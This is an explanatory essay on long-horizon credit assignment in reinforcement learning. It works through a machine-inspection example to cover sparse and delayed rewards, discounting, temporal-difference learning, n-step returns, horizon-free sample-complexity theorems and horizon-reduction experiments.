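# Long-horizon credit assignment for sparse and delayed consequences

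## What makes a consequence hard to learn from?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each past action contributed to an outcome. It arises whenever a learner acts many times before seeing the outcome, as when a chess player loses after sixty moves and wonders which one was the mistake. The problem is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and observing the results, without being told the right ones.

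Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary. The program, or agent, observes its situation (the state) and picks an action by a rule called a policy, which training changes. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a number, the reward. One complete run from start to final outcome is an episode, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it. The agent's task is to maximise the return, meaning the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return at step t as

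Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full however late it comes, which works when the episode has a known length.

Chance usually plays a part, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns, and learning has to work with averages. The value function gives the expected return from a state s if the agent follows its policy from there on:

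V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

A companion function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in that state and only then goes back to its policy. The advantage is the gap between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. Training is meant to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, but the agent has to estimate these advantages from the episodes it has completed.

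### An inspection that an agent may skip

Suppose an agent looks after a machine and can skip an inspection. Skipping gains 1 unit of reward today but raises the chance of a failure 200 days later from 0.1% to 0.3%. A failure loses 1,000 units, so the added risk lowers expected reward by 2 units, and skipping loses 1 unit on average.

In the notation above, with γ = 1, Q(skip) is 1 − 3 = −2 and Q(inspect) is −1. If the agent currently skips half the time, the value of the situation is −1.5, so skipping has an advantage of −0.5 and inspecting has an advantage of +0.5. This calculation is easy with the two probabilities, but the agent does not know them. When it skips, it observes a saved unit and then, 200 days later, almost always nothing.

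### The credit assignment problem

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) gave the problem its classic statement. A chess game ends in a win or a loss, but that result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" The simplest answer is to divide it equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only where the decisions contributed more or less independently, and that machines built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

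The same paper describes a program by Friedberg that was meant to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each instruction more likely to reappear in the same position. The method learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to credit assignment, because the program rewarded instructions individually even though an instruction is useful only as part of a group.

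Minsky quoted the computer scientist Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. A result with three possibilities carries at most 1.6 bits, however long the game. Programs have since learned chess from results alone, but they played millions of games against themselves, so Newell's concern still applies when a learner can complete only a limited number of episodes.

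Richard Sutton studied the temporal credit assignment problem in his 1984 doctoral thesis. This line of work led to temporal-difference learning, which uses each new prediction to correct the previous one before the final outcome is known. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for large language models, covers 56 core methods for assigning credit and describes the problem as the shared bottleneck in training these models to reason and to act as agents. According to the survey, the problem gets harder as the sequences of actions grow longer and more complex.

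For most of this history, researchers shared a rough idea of credit but worked without a definition. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines credit assignment as the problem of learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. A function K(c, a, g) takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of that influence, and the agent has to approximate K from data. Q and the advantage are two possible choices of K, and the survey lists seven more.

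An action can be optimal without influencing the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the first action alone determines the result. Every later action belongs to some optimal policy, but none of them affects the result. An agent could behave perfectly there while holding wrong beliefs about which of its actions mattered.

The finite amount of experience also matters. If the agent could try both options in the same situation without limit, the averages would eventually give it Q for each. Its experience is limited, though, and some consequences take much more of it to learn from than others. Exploration is the related problem of getting the relevant experience in the first place. An agent that has never inspected the machine has no data on inspecting, and credit assignment methods can't supply it.

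### Four difficulties that people run together

Sparse rewards and delayed rewards are different problems, though Pignatelli and colleagues note that the literature frequently confuses them. The machine failure is hard to learn from for four reasons, each of which can occur without the others: it is late, it is rare, many other actions also affect it, and identifying its cause requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

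**Lateness.** When a loan always falls due after 200 days, the delay is the only difficulty. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of delay. Sometimes an early action pays off only if the right actions follow, as when an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens. In other cases, nothing that happens in between matters much and the result simply takes time to appear. This second kind is hard to learn from because most credit assignment methods rely on recency. If a machine fails on day 200, they will blame what the agent did on day 199, even if an earlier action caused the failure.

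**Rarity** makes a consequence hard to learn from. The usual technical term is sparse reward. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn with limited guidance from a language model, defines it as a reward that is typically zero until the agent reaches its goal, and distinguishes it from delayed reward, where an action's consequences appear only several steps later. Sparse reward in this sense is rare within an episode, as in chess, where every game still ends with a result. The machine failure is rare across episodes, which is worse because 997 of 1,000 skips end without one.

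Suppose each skipped inspection saves 1 unit but has a 0.3% chance of causing a failure that costs 1,000 units. After 100 skips, an agent has saved 100 units and has a 74% chance of having seen no failure. If it instead sees one failure in its first ten skips, it will estimate an average failure cost of 100 units per skip, when the true average is 3.

Pignatelli and colleagues formally measure how little information such experience contains by how much knowing the action would change one's forecast of the return, averaged over the situations that arise under a policy. They call an environment ε-information-sparse if this quantity is at most ε even for the most informative policy. The same calculation for the machine failure alone, with an agent that skips half the time, gives about 0.0004 bits per decision, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely actions that fully determined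 the outcome.

**Other influences.** A basket in basketball comes quickly, and dozens of times a game, but several passes lead to it and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The same problem arises with the machine over a longer period. During the 200 days, the agent also sets loads, orders parts and schedules repairs, all of which affect whether the machine fails, as does the weather. Even if the agent makes just one yes-or-no decision a day, there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible sequences of decisions, and a single number at the end to judge them by. *SpikeCredit* (2026), which concerns control tasks with sparse rewards, states that many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final result, so useful actions are hard to tell from incidental ones.

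A consequence can be hard to learn from because the alternative is unobserved. Someone takes a pill for a headache and feels better within the hour. The outcome is prompt and common, and there is one obvious candidate cause, but headaches also go away by themselves. To learn whether the pill helped, the person would need to know what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

The machine example has the same problem. One of every three failures that follow a skipped inspection would have happened anyway (assuming that an inspection never causes a failure), and the wreckage may look the same in all three cases. Waiting longer does not help, because the agent never sees what would have happened if it had inspected. Some harms don't even involve a visible event. For example, a user's mood may sink over weeks of talking to a chatbot, and it might have sunk anyway.

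Pignatelli and colleagues see a trade-off between learning an action's causal influence and learning its Q-value. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable and would still hold when the agent's experience changes, but it is notoriously hard to infer from observed associations. Q is easier to learn because it records a statistical association between actions and outcomes. That association is enough to choose well in a familiar setting, but it is less reliable when the setting changes.

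### How many trials the inspection example takes

In the cleanest possible experiment, an experimenter decides at random whether the agent inspects or skips, each trial is independent, and each failure can come only from its own trial. How many trials of each option would it take to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%?

The standard formula for comparing two proportions needs two conventions. A significance level of 5% means accepting a one-in-twenty risk of announcing a difference when there is none. A power of 80% means having four chances in five of detecting the difference if it is real. These correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of trials per option is

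n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.003, the bracket is 0.00399 and the denominator is 0.000004, so n is about 7,800. The expected number of failures is then roughly 8 among the inspected machines and 23 among the others. An agent that faced one such decision a day would need 15,600 days, or nearly 43 years, to complete both halves of the experiment.

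Most of this burden comes from rarity. If the failure rates were 1% and 3%, which have the same threefold ratio, about 770 trials of each option would be enough. The formula does not include the 200-day delay.

Even 7,800 trials are only enough to show whether skipping raises the failure rate at all. The agent needs to know whether the rise outweighs the unit saved by skipping, which happens when it exceeds 0.1 percentage points. Distinguishing the true rise of 0.2 points from a rise of 0.1 takes about four times as many trials, roughly 31,000 each with and without skipping, because the difference is half as large. An agent learning on the job would usually need more, because its trials would overlap, with many decisions affecting the same machine.

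### Why harms tend to look like this

A coding agent rewarded for passing a test has a consequence that is easier to learn from. The result arrives within seconds or minutes, and a fair share of attempts pass. The test covers a known piece of code, which limits how many other actions could have affected the result. The counterfactual is also easy to check by running the test on the old code to see whether it fails.

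Now suppose the same agent leaves a security hole in its code. An attacker may never find it, or may find it a year later, after other people have changed the code around it many times. If an attacker does break in through the hole, it may be unclear whether they would have found another way in without it.

This asymmetry arises partly because people build ways to measure what they want. Someone wrote the test because passing it was the point of the task, whereas often nobody set out to measure the harm. There is also a selection effect, because developers would notice and correct an agent's mistakes if they caused obvious damage every day. The harms that remain in a system after some use are therefore disproportionately late, rare or ambiguous. Safeguards add to the difficulty, because when a serious accident requires several things to go wrong at once, any single lapse raises its probability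 only slightly, and most lapses bring no penalty.

This pattern has exceptions. An agent that deletes a production database causes immediate harm that is easy to trace. Many benefits are as hard to learn from as the machine failure, including the value of the inspection, which consists of failures that do not happen. But an agent trained on whatever is easy to measure will see the one unit it saves every time it skips the inspection, and the 1,000-unit loss only three times in a thousand.

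## Is a long delay an obstacle in itself?

When a machine fails 200 days after an agent skipped its inspection, the delay causes three separate problems. The agent makes other decisions in the meantime that also affect the machine. Its training may give later losses less weight. The people training the agent also have to wait 200 days for a result. Without these effects, a delay would do little harm, because the agent could record the skipped inspection and check the result when it came in, as a bank does with a loan.

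The way in which a task is long therefore matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which a language-model agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Its only two changes to the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, were what mattered. The paper also distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, since repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty.

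### Noise from the decisions in between

Suppose two actions lead to average outcomes that differ by d, and the agent makes k more decisions before it sees the outcome. Each of those decisions adds an independent random amount with variance s² to the outcome. These variances add up, so the outcome has variance ks², and the average over n episodes of each action has variance ks²/n. The difference between the two averages therefore has variance 2ks²/n.

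Under the earlier conventions (5% significance and 80% power), d has to be 2.8 standard errors. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2ks²/n) and solving for n gives the number of episodes per action:

n = 2.8² × 2ks²/d² ≈ 16ks²/d²

If d and s are both 1, an agent needs 160 episodes per action when ten decisions follow, and 3,200 when 200 follow. An agent that takes eighty steps to finish a twenty-step task needs about four times as many episodes to learn from it as one that finishes in twenty.

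This formula includes the number of decisions but not the time between them. Two hundred moves in a fast computer game add as much noise as 200 daily decisions, and 200 days without a decision add none of this noise.

The variance depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the later decisions all go wrong together, say because they rely on the same faulty sensor, the variance can reach k²s², which for 200 decisions is 200 times the variance under independence. If each decision corrects the errors of the one before, as a thermostat does, the variance may hardly grow.

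A late reward can also depend on a series of successes. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) models a task as a set of prerequisites, each of which the agent meets with a fixed probability. With 50 prerequisites and a 90% chance of meeting each, the agent reaches the goal in 0.5% of episodes. The difficulty here is mostly that rewards are rare, although they are rare because the task is long.

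The same noise affects the training of neural networks. A network learns by following a gradient, which specifies how to change each of its parameters. The simplest policy-gradient method estimates it from one episode as

ĝ = R × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_H)

where R is the return, H is the horizon and uₜ is the change that would make the action at step t more likely. Every step gets the same R, whether or not its action contributed anything. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) likens the sum to a random walk, whose variance grows with every step, and attributes sudden collapses in training to this noise. Under simplifying assumptions, *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives a variance that grows roughly in proportion to H. It proposes evolution strategies instead, which try out random changes to the model's parameters and move towards the ones that earn higher returns. This removes the sum over actions, but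 longer tasks can still be harder because their returns may distinguish less well between good and bad attempts.

Variance does not always grow in proportion to the horizon. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance of returns can grow exponentially with the horizon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* rejects any universal multiplier based only on the horizon, because the noise also depends on how the terms for different steps correlate, which episodes the policy produces, and the baseline (a typical return that training subtracts from R). The survey's position seems right, because the result above depends heavily on independence. Experimental results are also mixed. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a fixed training horizon of 50 helped agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several apps, but made training unstable on BFCL, a benchmark of calls to software functions.

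### What discounting does to the inspection

Discounting can make a late harm look unimportant even to an agent that knows the risk exactly. With γ = 0.99 a day, a loss 200 days away keeps 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its weight. Skipping the inspection saves 1 unit today and adds 2 units of expected loss later, which discounting reduces to 0.27. Skipping therefore looks 0.73 units better than inspecting, although it loses 1 unit on average. More data would not help, because the agent already knows the machine's risk.

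The preference reverses at a discount factor of about 0.9965, where 2γ²⁰⁰ = 1. A small increase in the discount factor, from 0.99 to just above 0.9965, therefore changes whether the agent inspects.

Ordinary impatience would not justify a daily discount factor of 0.99. An interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to a daily factor of about 0.99987, and at that rate the failure, 200 days away, keeps 97% of its weight. The factor also usually applies per decision, so its effect depends on how often the agent acts. If the agent made ten decisions a day, the failure would be 2,000 steps away and would keep about two billionths of its weight at 0.99.

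One reason to discount anyway is that giving later rewards less weight reduces noise. Suppose each of the 200 days adds independent noise of equal size to that day's reward. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total has only about as much variance as 49 undiscounted days, so the agent can learn an action's immediate effects from a quarter as many episodes as it would need without discounting. But an effect that arrives on day 200 shrinks to 13% of its size, and learning it takes about 14 times as many episodes as without discounting.

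Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used discounting to stop language models from reasoning longer than necessary. The reward for a correct answer shrank as the reasoning before it grew longer. The models' reasoning became substantially shorter on several mathematics benchmarks, while their accuracy matched that of models trained without discounting.

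They also give an example of how this can go wrong. One policy always succeeds but sometimes takes an extra step, and another finishes sooner but succeeds only with probability 0.9. If the reliable policy takes its extra step half the time, a discount factor below about 0.93 favours the unreliable one.

The Blackwell discount factor is the threshold above which discounting no longer changes which policies are best. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that one exists for every decision problem with finitely many states and actions. For the inspection, it is the 0.9965 calculated above. But that calculation used the size of the risk and the length of the delay, which are most of what the agent has to learn. A designer who doesn't know them can set γ very close to 1, but then most of the noise returns.

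### Does learning take more episodes as the horizon grows?

Researchers long assumed that delay in itself makes learning harder. In *Open Problem* (2018), Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal pointed out that the best theorems of the time showed almost no such effect, and suspected that technical assumptions had hidden it. Much of the earlier work limited the reward at each step to 1/H, where H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. This rules out a single large reward at the end. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total reward of an episode, to at most 1. They conjectured that the number of episodes needed would then grow polynomially with the horizon, for instance in proportion to H or H².

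Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with a method whose episode count grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of H. Lengthening the horizon from 100 steps to a million multiplies that factor by only 27. A year later, Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the horizon altogether. Their algorithm needs at most

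(|S||A|)^O(|S|) × log(1/δ) / ε⁵

episodes. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the shortfall from the best policy that one is willing to accept (as a fraction of the largest possible total reward), and δ is the chance that the algorithm fails. The O in the exponent stands for an unspecified constant multiple.

A long episode in an environment with few states must revisit them many times. If there are ten states, an episode of 10,000 steps visits each one 1,000 times on average, so a longer horizon also provides more data per episode.

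Small errors do not build up over all those steps because they mostly cancel. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the agent estimates the probabilities as 50.5% and 49.5%, a typical error after 10,000 observations. For a particular sequence that reaches each state 5,000 times, the error on the first state multiplies the sequence's estimated probability by 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹. But the two probabilities must sum to 1, so the agent underestimates the other state's probability, which multiplies the estimate by 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰. The combined factor is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Li and colleagues use this cancellation to show that the agent's estimates stay within a constant factor of the truth for nearly all sequences, however long.

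The agent also has to reach the relevant states. The number of policies that can change from step to step grows exponentially with H, but there are |A|^|S| fixed policies, which assign one action to each state, regardless of H. Li and colleagues prove that if a changing policy can visit a state often, some fixed policy visits it at least a certain fraction as often, and this fraction depends only on the number of states. The algorithm can therefore explore by trying the fixed policies.

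Limiting the total reward to 1 also limits the noise. A quantity between 0 and 1 has variance of at most 1/4, so ks² in the formula for comparing two actions cannot exceed 1/4. The number of episodes per action is then at most about 4/d², whatever k is. The limit does not make small effects easier to detect, because d is now a fraction of the largest possible total. If each of k decisions can add 1 unit, an effect of 1 unit is only 1/k of the total, so detecting it requires finer accuracy as k grows.

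The inspection shows how much data that accuracy can require. A failure loses 1,000 units and the right choice gains 1 unit on average, so ε has to be about 0.001. The factor 1/ε⁵ alone is then 10¹⁵. With ten states and two actions, even a constant of 1 in the exponent multiplies this by another 10 trillion.

*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later improved these numbers. It shows that over K episodes the regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy, is at most about √(|S||A|K) + |S|⁸|A|³, up to logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best possible result for problems with one decision per episode. The second term doesn't depend on K, and with |S| = 10 states and |A| = 2 actions it is 800 million. An agent can lose at most 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative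 until the agent has completed at least that many episodes. Whether this term can be avoided is an open question.

These theorems also assume that the agent sees the full state, that there are few states, and that the rules stay the same from step to step. Zhou and colleagues note that some growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general if the rules can differ at every step. The other two assumptions don't hold for the machine. A crack that no sensor detects is part of the state, but the agent can't see it. If today's risk depends on which inspections the agent skipped over the last 200 days, the state has to include that record, which has 2²⁰⁰ possible values. For a language model, the state is the entire text so far. It grows with every token, so no state recurs within an episode and the argument from repeated visits does not apply.

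In practice, long horizons remain a serious problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on fixed records of past behaviour. They used up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and removed complications such as learning from images. All four standard methods they tested still failed completely at the hardest of four tasks, which involved moving eight cubes. Models up to 35 times larger did not fix this, but methods that shortened the horizon helped considerably. Park and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to errors that accumulate in learned values. These results are consistent with the theorems, which concern the best possible algorithm for a small set of states, but they make the theorems a poor guide to how current methods perform.

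*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon by cutting experience into short segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If someone cut the machine's records into 100-day segments, no segment would contain both a skipped inspection and the failure it caused.

### Waiting for results

Calendar time is a separate problem, and using more machines can reduce it. The experiment that would take one agent nearly 43 years needs 7,800 trials of each option. With 15,600 machines, all the trials could start on the same day and finish 200 days later.

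However, training usually takes more than one round. In each round, the agent tries a policy, sees the results and changes the policy. A round can't start until the previous one ends, so ten rounds of 200 days take 2,000 days, about five and a half years, no matter how many machines run in parallel.

*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of policies an agent must deploy grows, in the worst case, almost in proportion to the horizon, even if it can collect a large batch of episodes with each one. This is because the agent cannot explore the later part of a task until it has learned how to get there.

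Suppose, for example, that a combination lock takes 200 correct yes-or-no choices to open, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. If a million agents choose at random, about one of them will get the first 20 choices right. In the next round, all of them start with those 20 and discover about 20 more, so they need ten rounds in total. To finish in one round, they would need around 2²⁰⁰ attempts. Huang and colleagues exclude batches that grow exponentially like this, since nobody could collect them.

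The horizon-free theorems count episodes and ignore how many times the agent must stop and change its policy. A long task can also be difficult even if its rules never change. In the video game Breakout, for example, a player who can't yet clear most of the bricks never sees what the game is like afterwards.

Problems with a single decision are much easier in this respect. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews results showing that the number of batches for these problems needs to grow only with log log T, where T is the number of trials. For a billion trials, log log T is about 3. With H decisions per episode, the lower bound on the number of batches includes a term proportional to H/log T. The paper also lists practical reasons to change the policy rarely, including the safety tests and regulatory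 approval that a new medical policy needs before use.

An agent could instead change its policy every day and use each result when it arrives. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, with losses that may vary arbitrarily from one episode to the next. It shows that the extra regret grows with the square root of the total delay, the sum of the delays over all episodes. If one machine completes an episode a day and each result takes 200 days, the total delay after T days is 200T. Ignoring constants and the horizon, the average extra loss per episode is then about √(200/T), which is 0.32 after 2,000 days and 0.1 after 20,000.

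Running more machines does not lower these figures. A thousand machines complete a thousand times as many episodes, but they also have a thousand times as many results pending at any moment, and the two effects cancel. In this worst case, the average loss from the delay depends on how many days have passed.

Kulkarni and colleagues also found a use for delay. Their algorithm waits before evaluating a policy so that it can use data from later episodes while it continues to update. It keeps only some of those episodes, chosen to look as if the old policy had produced them. The extra delay does not worsen the overall rate of learning, but the method depends on the policy changing slowly.

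Over a long horizon, even small changes to a policy compound. If an update makes each of 200 chosen actions 1% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 7 times as likely. At 5% per action, the factor is about 17,000. Results from the old policy then provide little information about how the new one behaves, because the new policy mostly produces sequences that the old one almost never did.

The environment can also change during the delay. By the time failures from skipped inspections appear, the manufacturer may have replaced the part that used to fail, or the operators may be running the machines harder. The regret bound compares the agent with the best single policy over the whole period, so it is a weak guarantee if that policy works well in only the first half.

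## How far can value functions stand in for outcomes that have not arrived?

An agent can avoid much of this waiting if something it sees early predicts the outcome. If skipping an inspection leaves a part visibly worn by day 10, and worn parts often fail later, the agent can learn from the wear instead of waiting until day 200. A value function makes this possible because the estimated value drops as soon as the agent observes a change for the worse. But the agent has to learn these values, and it can't always tell when they are wrong.

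### Temporal-difference learning on a short chain

The most direct way to learn a value function is the Monte Carlo method: wait until an episode ends, then move the value of each state in it towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the value towards the next reward plus the current estimate for the next state:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, which measures how much better or worse things look after one step than before it. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate.

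Suppose an agent always passes through four states, A, B, C and D, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving D. All values start at 0, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. On the first pass, the values of A, B and C stay at 0, because each state brings no reward and leads to a state whose value is still 0. The TD error at D is 1, so D's value rises to 0.5. On the second pass, C leads to a state with a value of 0.5, so C's value rises to 0.25. The effect of the reward moves back one state per pass and reaches A on the fourth.

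| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

A Monte Carlo learner would have raised all four values to 0.5 after one pass. With TD learning in a chain of 200 states, the first state's value stays at 0 for 199 passes and takes about 400 to get halfway to its correct level (about 2,000 if α is 0.1). The passes don't have to be new episodes, so the lag mostly adds computation. The agent can replay one stored record many times, or update the states from last to first, which carries part of the reward back to the first state in a single pass.

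TD learning has an advantage when outcomes are noisy and different actions lead to the same intermediate states. In this chain, every episode is the same, so TD learning has no advantage to offset the lag.

### The inspection with a wear reading

Let a sensor read the machine's wear on day 10. The reading is high in 20% of the cases in which the agent skipped the inspection and in 5% of those in which it inspected. After a high reading the machine fails on day 200 with probability 1.37%, and after a normal one with probability 0.033%, whatever the agent did on day 0. Wear therefore carries the whole effect of skipping, and the numbers reproduce the original failure rates:

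Skip: 0.20 × 1.37% + 0.80 × 0.033% = 0.3%
Inspect: 0.05 × 1.37% + 0.95 × 0.033% = 0.1%

A failure loses 1,000 units, so a high reading has a value of −13.7 and a normal one a value of −0.3. An agent that knows these values can compare skipping with inspecting by counting high readings. For high-reading rates of 20% and 5%, the formula for comparing two proportions gives about 72 trials per option, compared with 7,800 when counting failures directly. The results also arrive 190 days sooner. To find out whether the added risk of skipping outweighs the unit it saves, the agent needs about 290 trials per option, compared with 31,000 when counting failures.

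The gain comes from lower noise. After a skip, the loss from failure is almost always 0 and occasionally 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 55 units. The value on day 10 is either −13.7 or −0.3, with a standard deviation of about 5. Both have the same average, so the agent still estimates the right quantity, but with about a hundredth of the variance.

All of this assumes that the agent already knows how often worn machines fail. If it doesn't, it has to wait for failures to find out. An agent that skips inspection half the time gets a high reading in one trial out of eight, and would need about 4,800 trials just to establish that high wear raises the failure rate. That is still less than a third of the 15,600 trials in the direct comparison, because every failure after a high reading is evidence about wear, whether or not the agent had inspected that machine. But most of the hundredfold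 gain depends on older failure records, which also took time to collect.

Once the agent has learned the link between wear and failure, it can reuse it to evaluate other changes. For example, it can use the same wear reading to determine whether running the machine at a lower load prevents failures, provided load also affects failure only through wear.

### Relying less on the estimate

If V is wrong, TD learning builds the error into the values of earlier states. An n-step return reduces the problem by counting n actual rewards before it turns to V:

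G(n) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1 this is the TD rule above, and once n reaches the end of the episode it is the Monte Carlo return. In the four-state chain, two-step returns move the effect of the reward back two states per pass.

The choice of n trades bias against variance. An agent that has seen few failures might value a high wear reading at −5 when the correct value is −13.7. With n = 10, it would estimate that skipping adds 0.7 units of expected loss, when the true figure is 2. Skipping saves 1 unit, so it looks profitable, and more trials won't correct the error as long as V stays the same. With n = 200, the agent ignores V and its estimate is right on average, but it again needs 31,000 trials per option.

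A λ-return avoids committing to a single n by averaging over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step:

G(λ) = (1 − λ) × [G(1) + λG(2) + λ²G(3) + …]

Any n that runs past the end of the episode gives the complete return. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo. With λ = 0.9, the average n is about 10. An outcome 200 steps away then has less than a billionth of the weight, so the agent depends almost entirely on V to learn about it. To give the complete return half the weight at that distance, λ would have to be about 0.9965. The same trade-off applies to the value functions used in language-model training, which researchers call critics.

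### Errors that accumulate over the horizon

Each one-step update copies the next state's error into the current state and may add a new one. If the agent's estimates after a skip gain an error of 0.005 units per day, the total over 200 days is 1 unit, enough to make skipping look as good as inspecting. With 50-step returns, only four updates span the same period, so the same error per update adds up to 0.02 units.

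Park and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of between 256 and 4,096 states. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the lock opens, so the correct value of a state is minus the number of steps left. They trained one network with one-step TD learning and another with 64-step returns, and gave each the kind of data that suited it best.

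As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster. The two networks had similar TD errors, so each one's predictions agreed about equally well with its own later predictions. But the one-step learner's values were much further from the correct ones, and the error grew with the distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. This is worrying for delayed harms because the TD error is the check a learner can make without waiting, and values that are consistent from one day to the next can still be badly wrong about day 200.

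The same paper's robot experiments used four harder tasks and up to a billion recorded steps. A humanoid had to cross a large maze, and a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes and solve two versions of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. The records came from scripts that pursued random goals, such as pressing buttons in an arbitrary order. The agent had to learn from these records to reach whichever goal the experimenters set, with no reward until it got there.

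To test whether poor data explained the failures of standard methods on these tasks, Park and colleagues trained the same methods on records from the same scripts for easier versions, with two cubes or 16 buttons. The methods generally did well. They also made nine kinds of change to SAC+BC, a standard method that learns values by one-step TD learning and keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour. The changes included five times as much training and networks with up to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. Some changes helped in the maze, but none was as effective overall as shortening the horizon.

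One way to shorten it was to give SAC+BC n-step returns, with n at 25 or 50, and leave its networks and the rest of its training objective alone. Park and colleagues also built a method called SHARSA, which shortens the policy's horizon as well. A high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals that lie 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a value function trained on n-step returns picks the best. A low-level policy then imitates recorded actions that led to similar states. The success rates, in per cent, were:

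| Task | SAC+BC | SAC+BC with n-step returns | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 16 | 71 | 96 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 16 | 36 | 71 |
| Humanoid maze (100 million steps) | 36 | 91 | 53 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 21 |

All rows except the maze are for a billion recorded steps.

The first two columns give the clearest evidence that long chains of value estimates hurt performance, because the two methods differ only in the length of the return. The cube result is weaker evidence. SHARSA's 21% comes almost entirely from one of five test goals, and it reached 36% with a tenth of the data. A method that imitated the records through subgoals, without any value function, reached 27%. On that task, the gain came from the policy's shorter horizon.

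The n-step returns also introduced a bias, because the actions inside each segment come from the records and the policy in training might have chosen others. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume near-optimal behaviour within short segments. They describe their two-level approach as only mitigating the accumulation of errors, since no method mastered all four tasks.

### What a shorter horizon can lose

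*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses small counterexamples to prove that a shorter horizon can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, which might seem to contradict these results. In one counterexample, an agent goes left or right, then passes through a long chain of states that is the same either way. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. A learner trained only on segments from the middle of the chain gets identical data for both choices, so no algorithm can determine from that data which choice was better.

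Another counterexample resembles an agent that skips one inspection after another. A greedy action earns 1 unit at every step, but taking it even once causes a large loss just after the segment ends. A learner that adds up only the rewards within each segment will always prefer the greedy action, however large the loss is.

An n-step return can avoid this second trap because the V at its end includes losses still to come. The paper counts such returns as horizon reduction, but the learner in its greedy example uses no V and ignores everything after the segment. Whether a value function helps depends on what the state contains. If someone splits the machine's records at day 100 and the state includes wear, the agent can learn from the first half that skipping leads to wear and from the second half that wear leads to failure. If no sensor measures wear, the agent has no way to connect the two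 halves.

Park and colleagues gave their agents exact measurements of the robots and objects, so the state contained the information that mattered. The two papers are therefore compatible, and the counterexamples explain why success on those tasks may not carry over to a problem where the damage is hidden.

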